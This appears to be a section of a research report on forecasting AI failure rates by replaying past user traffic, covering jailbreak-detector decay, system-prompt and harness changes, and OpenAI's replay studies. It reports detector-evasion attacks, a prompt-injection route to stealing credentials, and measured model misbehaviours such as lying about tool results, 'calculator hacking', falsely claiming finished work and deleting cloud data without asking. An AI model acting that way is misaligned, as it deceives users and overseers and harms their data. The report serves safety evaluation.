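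The regularly retrained detector missed most attacks when the change was more sudden. Piet and colleagues tested it on two types of computer-generated attack that were not in the dataset. Of the attacks that obtained a harmful reply, it caught only 10% of one type and 14% of the other. A second system, which looked for signs that a request's wording could also get the model to answer other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%. It was less accurate than the detector on familiar jailbreaks, so the researchers suggest using it to find new types on which to train the detector.

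Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or did not try to evade it. The decay they measured came from changes in which jailbreaks were popular. Some of those changes were probably responses to updates of the main model, and others may have been fashion. Attackers who target a detector can do far more damage. When Nasr and colleagues targeted four other detectors, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% of the time against the fourth.

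### Why old attacks are still worth testing

Most people who try to jailbreak a model are not researchers with large computing budgets. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, found in more than 2 million conversations that jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary messages. In WildChat, the complexity and toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly stable over time. The model's replies became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to a model update, and largely stayed so. They conclude that attackers and defenders are not in an escalating arms race.

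The lasting fall is good evidence that ordinary users did not quickly find a way around the update. The stable complexity is weaker evidence, because attackers can move from one family to another that is no more complex. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak only when both the request and the reply scored as toxic, so their count leaves out politely worded requests for dangerous information.

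In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about two years of testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies says that the Institute's expert attackers developed more sophisticated methods whenever defenders made progress. This is compatible with what Creo and colleagues found, because most users are not experts. But a few experts can have a large effect. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, one person wrote 63 successful attacks, all minor variations on one template. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

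Even so, the success rate per attempt stayed roughly constant for each model during the competition, rather than rising as participants learned. This may be partly because the researchers removed exact repeats of an attack on the same model and scenario, which would hide some reuse.

A forecast therefore needs an estimate of how many attackers adapt. In the ten-family example, if one fifth of attempts move to the tenth family and the rest continue as before, the success rate is 14%, nearly three times the replayed rate but far below the worst case.

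Rerunning old attacks also shows whether a new version has lost protections that an earlier one had. Franco ran two of the attack methods against all three Anthropic models, using the same harmful requests. Overall, they succeeded 5.8% of the time on Opus 4.8, 2.7% on Fable 5 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1. The cheaper method's success rate rose from 0.4% on Fable 5 to 7.6% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 also improved in one area, as the other method's success rate on requests related to child safety fell by nearly half.

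Franco used a newer model to generate the attacks on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, which may explain part of the increase. Franco is more confident that there was an increase than about its size. Running the newer attacking model against Fable 5 as well would show how much of the increase came from changing the attacking model.

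## How product changes alter what reaches the model

Users and attackers change what they send to a model, and developers change the product around it. If someone types "why does this test fail?" into a coding agent, the model also receives standing instructions from the developer, descriptions of its tools, notes from earlier sessions and, as it works, the contents of files. The question and these additions make up the model's *context*. Engineers call the software that assembles the context and runs the tools a *harness*.

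A log of users' messages therefore leaves out much of the model's input. A log of the whole context includes that input, but only as an old version of the product supplied it. A developer who has tested the successor model can predict some of the product changes that its abilities and faults will prompt (response shift), but a rule added after a lawsuit is much harder to predict.

### The system prompt

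The *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that a model reads before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the core system prompts of Claude's chat apps, and Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared those for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer one forbids quoting most song lyrics, a rule Anthropic added within days of news that two music publishers were suing it. Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. If the lawsuit was the reason, the rule would count as drift, since Fable 5 would have needed it too. Another new rule forbids drawing well-known characters, even with code. Willison suggests that Fable may now draw well enough for this to matter, in which case the rule would count as response shift.

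If a developer replays old requests for lyrics under the old prompt, the test measures a product that no longer exists. Substituting the new prompt only partly fixes this. If the old model had already quoted a verse, the verse is still in the prefix, even though the new rules make such a conversation unlikely.

Better models can also need fewer instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. For example, Anthropic replaced an instruction to write no code comments by default, which it had included because earlier models often wrote incorrect ones, with an instruction to match the surrounding code. Anthropic had worded its early instructions strongly partly to prevent disasters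 such as deleted files. Such disasters are rare, so coding evaluations are weak evidence about whether the shorter prompt still prevents them.

The prompt can also differ between models in the same product. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports that the prompt captured from Claude Code had 2,094 words for Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 but 830 for Opus 4.8 with memory switched on. A user who moves from Sonnet 5 to Opus 4.8 there therefore also changes the instructions the model receives.

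### How system prompts change between versions

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) studies the largest set of these documents, 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, merged from four public collections. A simple classifier assigned 58% of the words to tools and procedures and 5% to safety policy. These shares are approximate, because the classifier was right about 35 of 48 sample passages.

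Only 31 of the prompts were official, all published by Anthropic. Across 12 dated releases of the Claude Sonnet prompt, an average of 1,319 words changed per release. The average for Opus was 1,424. These counts include both additions and removals, so a replaced word counts twice. The revisions are still substantial, since recent official prompts have about 3,000 words. The official Opus prompt grew from 2,819 words for version 4.6 to 3,678 for 4.7, then shrank to 3,344 for 4.8.

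A series of leaked Claude prompts changed more than ten times as much, by about 15,000 words from one prompt to the next. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the leaked prompt gained 16,946 words and lost 9,959, and about 60% of the added words concerned tools. For five models with both a leaked and an official prompt, the leaked one was 6.6 times as long on average, partly because Anthropic leaves most tool instructions out of what it publishes. Safety policy made up 35% of the official text but 9% of the leaked text.

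The leaked series is still poor evidence of how much the real prompts changed. The people who extracted the prompts may have had different features switched on, and some texts may be partial or reconstructed. Patsakis and colleagues treat the large changes as a sign of instability in the leaked record, not as a history of the product. The full prompts probably change by more than 1,400 words per release, since their tool instructions must change too, but nobody can determine the amount from the leaks.

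The study also scores how much autonomy each prompt describes. Access to a command line, file editing, web browsing, memory and similar capabilities raises the score, and a requirement for approval lowers it. Anthropic's chat prompts took 18 of the top 25 places. The scores can't show whether developers grant each new version more freedom, because they rank prompts without tracking autonomy from one version to the next, and because a prompt can describe a tool that the product has switched off.

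Many prompts contain details that go out of date, such as dates, links and model names. The prompt for Anthropic's Cowork agent included model names 753 times. If a test replays an old prompt unchanged, it may give a newer model its predecessor's name and last year's date, which could also help the model recognise the test.

### Tools, long sessions and memory

When a product gives a model a tool, a description of the tool enters the context, and so does the tool's output each time the model uses it. New versions often add tools or change how existing tools return their results.

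Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, measured the effect of product changes while the model stayed the same. They ran one model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a harness for coding agents, and tested each release twice on 50 software bugs. The share of bugs fixed ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend. Some of that range is due to chance, because repeat runs of the same release on the same bug gave different results 12.3% of the time. That rate implies that 35 identical releases would have spread over about 10 percentage points.

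The change in the model's workload is much clearer. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process) per task, and the latest used about 668,000. The opening prompt had grown by only 8%, but the model took 18% more turns, and the harness sent the whole history again at each turn. One release, which included new versions of the search tools and a new format for tool output, raised token use by 52% in a day without fixing more bugs.

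A harness can also change how a model works without changing how often it succeeds. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) compared Opus 4.6 in two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, on 266 shared tasks. Success rates were similar, but 49.6% of the Claude Code runs lacked a structured plan, compared with 0.4% of the OpenCode runs. Someone using a safety grader that looks for unplanned actions could easily mistake a difference like this for one between models.

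In long sessions, the harness has to select what stays in the model's context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic made the harness clear the context and start again. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that these resets became unnecessary with Opus 4.5, which no longer had the fault. A log of long tasks from Sonnet 4.5 would therefore contain resets that a product designed for Opus 4.5 would not produce.

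Memory adds notes from earlier sessions to the model's input. Claude Code users used to save these notes themselves in a file, and newer versions save relevant notes automatically. Sessions recorded before that change lack the automatic notes, while later ones contain notes the predecessor wrote, which might differ from what the successor would have written. But if notes are kept after an upgrade, the successor will also start with its predecessor's notes in real use, so a test should include them.

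### Which model answers

A product can answer some requests with a different model from the one it is named after. Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. The product passes the requests they flag to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in less than 5% of sessions. A sample labelled "Fable 5" could therefore contain Opus replies, and removing them would also remove many of the most dangerous requests.

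This routing is response shift because Anthropic introduced it to contain Fable 5's abilities. The routing can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. By contrast, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the later Opus 5 passes cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does. Opus 5 may therefore answer kinds of requests that Fable 5 rarely answered, and Fable 5's replies are a poor source of tests for those requests.

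Routing affects outside testers too. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the product refused some of their prompts or routed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

Usage limits can also switch people to a different model. Collab365's *OpenAI swaps hidden fallback model in ChatGPT* reports that on 6 July 2026 OpenAI replaced the smaller model that takes over when people exceed their limit. Users can't select that model, so all its traffic comes from people who have already used ChatGPT heavily.

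### Permissions and other defaults

An agent's default permissions determine what it may do without asking, unless the user chooses to approve actions automatically. If a developer lets a new version run commands without asking, sessions from the old version will contain pauses for approval that the new version's sessions will not.

Developers also remove permissions. In an early design for Anthropic's hosted agents, code that Claude wrote ran in the same place as users' credentials, so an attacker could steal them by using a prompt injection to get Claude to look there. Anthropic considered limiting what the credentials could unlock, but that would have relied on assumptions about what an increasingly capable model could not do, so it moved them out of reach instead. A test recorded in the old design would still include credential theft as a possible failure, although the new design is meant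 to prevent it.

Other defaults matter because most people leave them alone. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the company lowered the default *reasoning effort*, which controls how much the model thinks, from high to medium in March 2026. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic added notices explaining how to change it. Effort also affects what the model reads, because the model takes more actions at higher effort and each action returns more tool output. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), Opus 4.8 took an average of 31.3 actions per task in Claude Code at low effort and 54.4 at the extra-high setting.

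### Prices, limits and customers

Prices and limits influence who uses a model and for what, even though they put nothing into the context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-5.6 Luna for free users and GPT-6 Sol for eligible paying users. Sol's ChatGPT traffic therefore contains no requests from free users, and a test drawn from it could become outdated on the day OpenAI gave free users access to Sol.

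An introductory offer can also change what reaches the model. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for its first two weeks, then charge extra for it until there was enough computing capacity. Conversations from those two weeks would have included some from people trying the model at no extra cost, many of whom might have saved it for difficult work once they had to pay. The offer ended early because the US government suspended the model.

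Developers can also sell one model to different customers as separate products. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and at launch Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The same θ then receives different traffic in each product, so D(θ), in the notation of performative prediction, is not a single distribution. Fable 5's failure rate on public traffic would be weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 fails when security specialists use it.

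### From chats to long agent sessions

These layers can change together when people move to a different kind of product. In mid-2025, Anthropic saw people using Claude mostly in conversations, but by its June 2026 Economic Index, sessions increasingly consisted of long agent tasks. Chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used the model, so Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling, which gives hourly figures, and added a classifier that labels what each session produced. Differences between the new figures and earlier ones may therefore reflect the change in method as well as the change in use.

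The report also compares how much sessions in different products left to Claude's judgement, which Anthropic rated on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than sessions in chat and Cowork, and about two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same work. For a blog post or article, the median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contained one human message. A replay that starts from the eighth message of a chat would be a poor test of a session in which the person writes only once.

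Claude Code users chose the powerful Opus models far more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when both groups used Sonnet. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. The comparison supports a large role for the product, but people who choose Claude Code may already be more willing to delegate.

### When users blamed the model

In spring 2026, many people complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products.

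| Change | In effect | Reason for the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Long waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster resumption | A bug kept removing it, making Claude forgetful and repetitive |
| Limits on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Opus 4.7 was wordy | One evaluation fell by 3% |

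The changes affected Claude Code, Cowork and Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, but not direct use of the models through the API. Because each change reached different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a general decline. Anthropic's usual evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

The length limits show how hard it can be to separate a model from its product. Anthropic added them on the day it released Opus 4.7, because of a fault in that model. Anyone who compared Claude Code before and after that day, 16 April, would have attributed the limits' effect to Opus 4.7. The limits also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so a change made for Opus 4.7 altered the older models' inputs too. Anthropic identified the cause by removing lines from the system prompt and retesting, and found that the limits had lowered the score for both Opus versions. It now plans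 to test every change to Claude Code's prompt on each model.

OpenAI staff investigated similar complaints about Codex after the launch of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make replies switch language affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had connected more outside tools. More sessions were also using *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary, and performance fell with each compaction. The team tested two months of prompt changes and found that they had not contributed, so a product change should not be assumed to be the cause without testing.

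A change to the product can also make a bad habit rarer without correcting the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. Its optional "Nerdy" personality, which added its own system prompt, accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions. Training had rewarded such metaphors for this personality, and the habit had spread to replies without it. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, and mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Someone reading logs from late March could have concluded that the model had improved. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had the personality but had begun training before OpenAI found the cause.

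The same can happen with more serious failures. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted Nazi references on X, sometimes without prompting. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on a bad update* (2025) reports that xAI attributed the posts to an update to code that ran before the model.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files in 0.4% of tasks. Its developer gives the successor extra safety training and releases it in a new product that asks for confirmation before deleting anything. Failures fall to 0.2%, and the tasks have not changed. The developer might credit the training, but running both models in both products could give these invented results:

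| | Old product | New product |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| New model | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The confirmation step produced the whole improvement here. A company that builds its own product on the new model without that step would still see failures in 0.4% of tasks. Although real use had become safer, it would be false to claim that the training carried over to it.

The conclusion would be the same if the developer had added the confirmation step because of the new model. The step would then be a case of response shift, but not an effect of the safety training. With different numbers, a worse product could also hide a real improvement in the model.

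The four-cell comparison varies the model and the traffic. If the product changes too, a full comparison needs eight failure rates, one for each combination of old or new model, product and traffic. The public usually sees only two of them: the rate for the old model in the old product on the old traffic, and the rate for the new model in the new product on the new traffic.

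## Replaying one version's conversations through the next

OpenAI has published the most direct test so far of how inaccurate forecasts from old traffic are. Its method, *Deployment Simulation*, replays conversations from one ChatGPT model through the next before release. Williams and colleagues used these replays to forecast failure rates, then compared the forecasts with the rates they measured after release. They studied the "Thinking" models of the GPT-5 series, which reason at length before they answer.

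### From a prefix to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from the predecessor's conversations, which gives it a set of prefixes.
2. The candidate model writes one new reply to each of these prefixes, in software that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The researchers fix the list of misbehaviours and the grading instructions for each. A language model grades the replies, and the share that shows a misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate.
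5. After release, the same graders label a sample of the successor's own traffic.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers made forecasts for the three upgrades between these models, the first two in retrospect. They tracked 20 misbehaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were kinds of dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

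For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release. It then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The results therefore can't have influenced the forecasts. After seeing the results, the team corrected two mistakes in the baselines, both of which had made replay look better than it was.

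The test covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI train on their data, and it excluded business accounts, file attachments and all traffic from Codex and the API. It therefore missed most of the agent work in which other studies found the largest changes. It also measured outcomes in the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release. If ChatGPT's users are as slow to bring harder work to a new model as the developers in Cursor's study were, the test ended before much of their response had begun.

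### Which way a failure rate will move

Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that each misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses *Challenging Prompts*, OpenAI's set of past conversations in which its models had misbehaved. It predicts that a misbehaviour will become more common if the new model fails on more of these conversations than the previous one did. The set covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over the three upgrades.

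In 13 of the 27, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Over all 27, including changes too small to matter much, replay was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so that test gave no direction, which counted as a miss. Excluding extremism, replay scores 9 out of 10 on large changes and Challenging Prompts scores 7 out of 10. Replay still scores higher, but ten cases are too few to show by how much.

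### How large the rate will be

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI measures error by dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller, so a forecast of 10 is off by a factor of 2 whether the true rate is 5 or 20. Across all three upgrades, it reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91.

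That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects which ones are common will correlate well with the outcome. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for a forecast of no change. Both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

The team's main registered test, which scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed counts, gave the same result. Replay did better than the previous rate on 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66).

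| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It was badly wrong about *calculator hacking*, in which a model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted that the rate would fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled, to 21 times the predicted rate.

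Most of the other rates changed less. When a rate hardly changes, the previous rate is an excellent forecast, and replay can only add errors. Replay's forecast was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was for three of the nine misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and for eight of the other eleven.

OpenAI reasonably emphasises the large changes because they matter most for a release decision. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, and selecting the ones that did guarantees that the forecast of no change will look bad. Overall, replay gives useful warning of large changes, but it also gives some false alarms and has given at least one serious false reassurance.

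Replay predicted both directions and rates better than Challenging Prompts did. The researchers turned results on those prompts into forecasts by fitting a line through three earlier models for each kind of content. Replay's forecasts were closer to the actual rates for 6 of the 9 kinds. The difference was barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat it as confirmation, because they had corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

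The audit for unknown misbehaviour has had one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective audit of GPT-5.1's replayed conversations showed that the method would have found it before release. An audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic found no new misbehaviour. The team calculated that it would very probably have noticed any that occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, assuming the audit never misses one that appears at least ten times.

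### Separating the environment from the prefixes

A replay can be wrong because the conversations have changed or because the replay software differs from the real product. To tell these apart, Williams and colleagues ran a second replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own traffic. That gives three rates for each misbehaviour:

- GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's prefixes, which is the forecast
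- GPT-5.4 replayed on its own prefixes
- GPT-5.4 in real use

The first two differ only in their prefixes, so their ratio is the *prefix error*. The last two differ only in the environment, so their ratio is the *environment error*. In the four-cell comparison, the prefix error compares the new model's two cells.

The two errors can offset each other. Suppose the three rates are 10, 20 and 12 per 100,000. The prefixes account for a factor of 2 and the environment for a factor of about 1.7 in the opposite direction, so the forecast is off by a factor of only 1.2. A forecast can therefore be accurate even when traffic has changed.

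For GPT-5.4, the environment caused the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the real product's, which they have since corrected.

This is the best evidence in the literature that old traffic can predict well. The 2.5 figure includes all changes in the prefixes, both users' responses to GPT-5.4 and changes that would have happened anyway. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January and the GPT-5.4 ones began on 12 March, so usage had time to change somewhat for reasons unrelated to the new model.

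But the figure comes from one upgrade, and replay may have predicted real use less accurately in an earlier one. When GPT-5.2 answered GPT-5.1's prefixes, it helped with violent wrongdoing in 6.2 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 24.9 in real use. A later replay of GPT-5.2, used as the baseline for GPT-5.4's forecast, gave 26.2. That replay presumably used GPT-5.2's own prefixes. If so, the change of prefixes could explain the roughly fourfold increase between the two replays, but so could a change in the software.

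A faulty environment can also hide prefix error. If the replay software rarely gives a model a chance to misuse its browser, calculator hacking will be rare on both old and new prefixes, and comparing them will show little about whether users now make more of the requests that provoke it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warned that replay estimates can be biased, sometimes significantly, because replaying GPT-5.4's traffic through GPT-5.4 itself did not reproduce the real rates. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore compares two replays. OpenAI had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answer conversation prefixes from GPT-5.5's traffic, then reported the relative change. For example, it forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

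Comparing two replays removes any error that affects both models equally, but not one that affects only one model's habits. The prefix error also remains, because both models answer the old traffic.

The replay software has also become more accurate. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own traffic through GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. However, the software had changed so much that OpenAI could no longer fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened. Forecasts from traffic can be proved wrong only if the developer keeps measuring them the same way, which conflicts with improving the method.

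### Changes between releases and changes within them

Williams and colleagues compared weekly failure rates for the first three models. For a typical misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next, which suggests that new releases were not the main cause of the variation. The largest changes, however, were greater between models than during a single deployment.

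OpenAI updated its system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in use, which could have changed the weekly rates even if traffic had stayed the same. Chance probably contributed too. The sample for GPT-5.2 averages about 27,000 conversations a week. If the weekly rates came from that sample, a misbehaviour found in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would have appeared about three times a week, and a count of one or six in a given week would not have been surprising.

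At face value, the variation suggests using the newest conversations available. The researchers had drawn theirs from a long period to cover more situations and average out seasonal differences, but later concluded that recent data might have been better. Newer prefixes would reduce the error from drift but do little about response shift.

### Conversations two to three years old

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private logs, but they can replay the public conversations in WildChat. Those users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were far weaker than the GPT-5 series, so replaying their conversations is also a severe test of whether old traffic is still useful for testing new models.

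Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to predict rates of misbehaviour. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations, and the average stayed below 3 for each model. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would show less of a given misbehaviour were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

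An increase from 1.75 to 2.44 is small for prefixes that old. It suggests that much ordinary misbehaviour depends more on the model than on the details of what people ask. WildChat's users also differed from ChatGPT's, since they had agreed to publish their conversations in return for free access, so the prefixes' age may account for only part of the increase.

The WildChat test works less well for agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended it to five OpenAI models and 19 misbehaviours. In six categories that they link to agent work, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, prediction errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. This is probably because WildChat contains few long tasks with tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single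 greeting.

The figure of 37 probably means that some forecasts failed completely while others held up, because a few forecasts close to zero can make an average of raw ratios enormous. It is not the size of a typical error, since the same post gives a mean error of 3.6 times across eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including the six agent-related categories.

Surprisingly, GPT-5.1 showed one agent-related failure, calculator hacking, about as often on WildChat's prefixes as in real use. People had written those prefixes long before any model was known to do this. Existing kinds of request can therefore sometimes bring out a new misbehaviour.

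Old prefixes also preserved much of the ranking between models. For each misbehaviour, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models by their rates on WildChat and again by their rates in real use. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also had GPT-5.4 judge replies by 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of those models had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates test conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, and their order was almost identical on both measures.

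That agreement has two possible explanations, and Sheahan and Carroll don't claim to know which is right. WildChat may measure a general safety that extends to serious situations, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect the ordinary failures that WildChat also contains. In the second case, the agreement would be weak evidence about rare and serious failures.

Outsiders also lack a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, which OpenAI's graders use to detect dishonesty. Hiding it from the graders raised the mean error from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

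### The old model's replies inside a prefix

The old model's replies in a prefix can influence the new model. Suppose the old model invented a search result, and two messages later the user asks for more detail about it. To answer honestly, the new model has to contradict an earlier reply that appears to be its own. If it makes up more detail instead, the grader counts a failure, although in real use the new model might have run the search, and there would have been no invented result to ask about.

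The influence can also make a model look safer than it is. If the predecessor refused a request at the start, the user may have given up or changed the subject. A more compliant successor would have gone on to the dangerous part, but the log contains no such conversation.

*TurnWise* (2026), a benchmark for conversations of several messages, found that having a weaker model write the earlier replies changed the scores of the models under test but usually not their ranking. The finding concerns the quality of answers, and safety may behave differently. The finding fits OpenAI's results, where replay predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

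*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a way to measure the influence of the assistant's replies directly. The method keeps every user message in a finished conversation unchanged and alters the assistant's replies, either all of them or one at a time. Any change in the final outcome must then come from the replies. A developer could use the same design to estimate how much of a forecast failure rate is due to the previous model's replies.

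The design deliberately leaves out how users would have reacted to different replies, which limits what it can show about real use. For example, a user who wrote "no, the other file" was correcting the old model's mistake, and the message makes no sense if the new model chose the right file. A fully realistic replay would need a person or another model to play the user.

OpenAI regenerates only one reply because, in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its forecasts. This is mild evidence that users' immediate reactions have little effect on average rates in chat. It doesn't cover failures that build up over many exchanges, such as a user's growing emotional dependence on the model, because the model's influence on the conversation is part of the failure.

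The prefix error for GPT-5.4 already includes the effect of old replies, because GPT-5.2's prefixes contained replies by GPT-5.2 while GPT-5.4's contained its own. The largest error, about 2.5 times, was therefore the combined result of that effect, users' adaptation and drift.

### Agent runs and simulated tools

With an agent, the record stops being usable much sooner. One reply by a coding agent can involve hundreds of commands, and the log holds results only for the commands the old agent ran. If the old agent opened one file and the new agent opens another, the log doesn't contain the result the new agent needs. If the new agent has a 90% chance at each step of doing what the old one did, it will still be following the record after 10 steps in about 35% of runs, and after 50 steps in about 0.5%.

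Researchers who train models to imitate others know this problem well. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) explains that a model trained on an expert's recorded behaviour does worse once it departs from that behaviour, because its own mistakes lead to situations the expert never met. DAgger, a method from 2011, deals with this by collecting data on the situations the learner itself reaches.

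OpenAI has done something similar when testing coding agents used by its own staff. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it drew prefixes from runs of both the predecessor and a pre-final version of the successor. The test therefore includes some of the successor's own behaviour and employees' reactions to it. OpenAI can do this only because its staff use a model before the public does.

Letting the new agent run its commands on live systems would solve the problem of missing results, but it could cause the very harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model play the part of the tools. They worked with about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees in Codex and gave the simulator four aids:

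- the original run, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could actually run commands
- a database of past commands and their results
- read-only access to network services

To test realism, they showed GPT-5.4 the real continuation of a run and one simulated by GPT-5.5, and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose simulations made without the aids 11.6% of the time, and those made with all four 49.5% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell real from simulated.

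A simulation can be convincing but wrong. A simulator could report that a test passed when the new agent's code would have failed it, and a judge who never ran the code might not notice. GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, so the two may have had the same blind spots, although the researchers spent eight rounds improving each against the other. A good simulation matters most when the new agent works very differently from the old one, but the original run is least useful in those cases.

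A more direct check is whether a replay reproduces known failure rates. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own Codex traffic with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. A replay also suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would be more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored employees' real use of Sol, it found increases similar in size to those the replay had predicted.

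The simulations have since become somewhat easier to recognise. In the same kind of test, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for the later GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had switched to a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the change may be due to a better judge rather than worse simulations.

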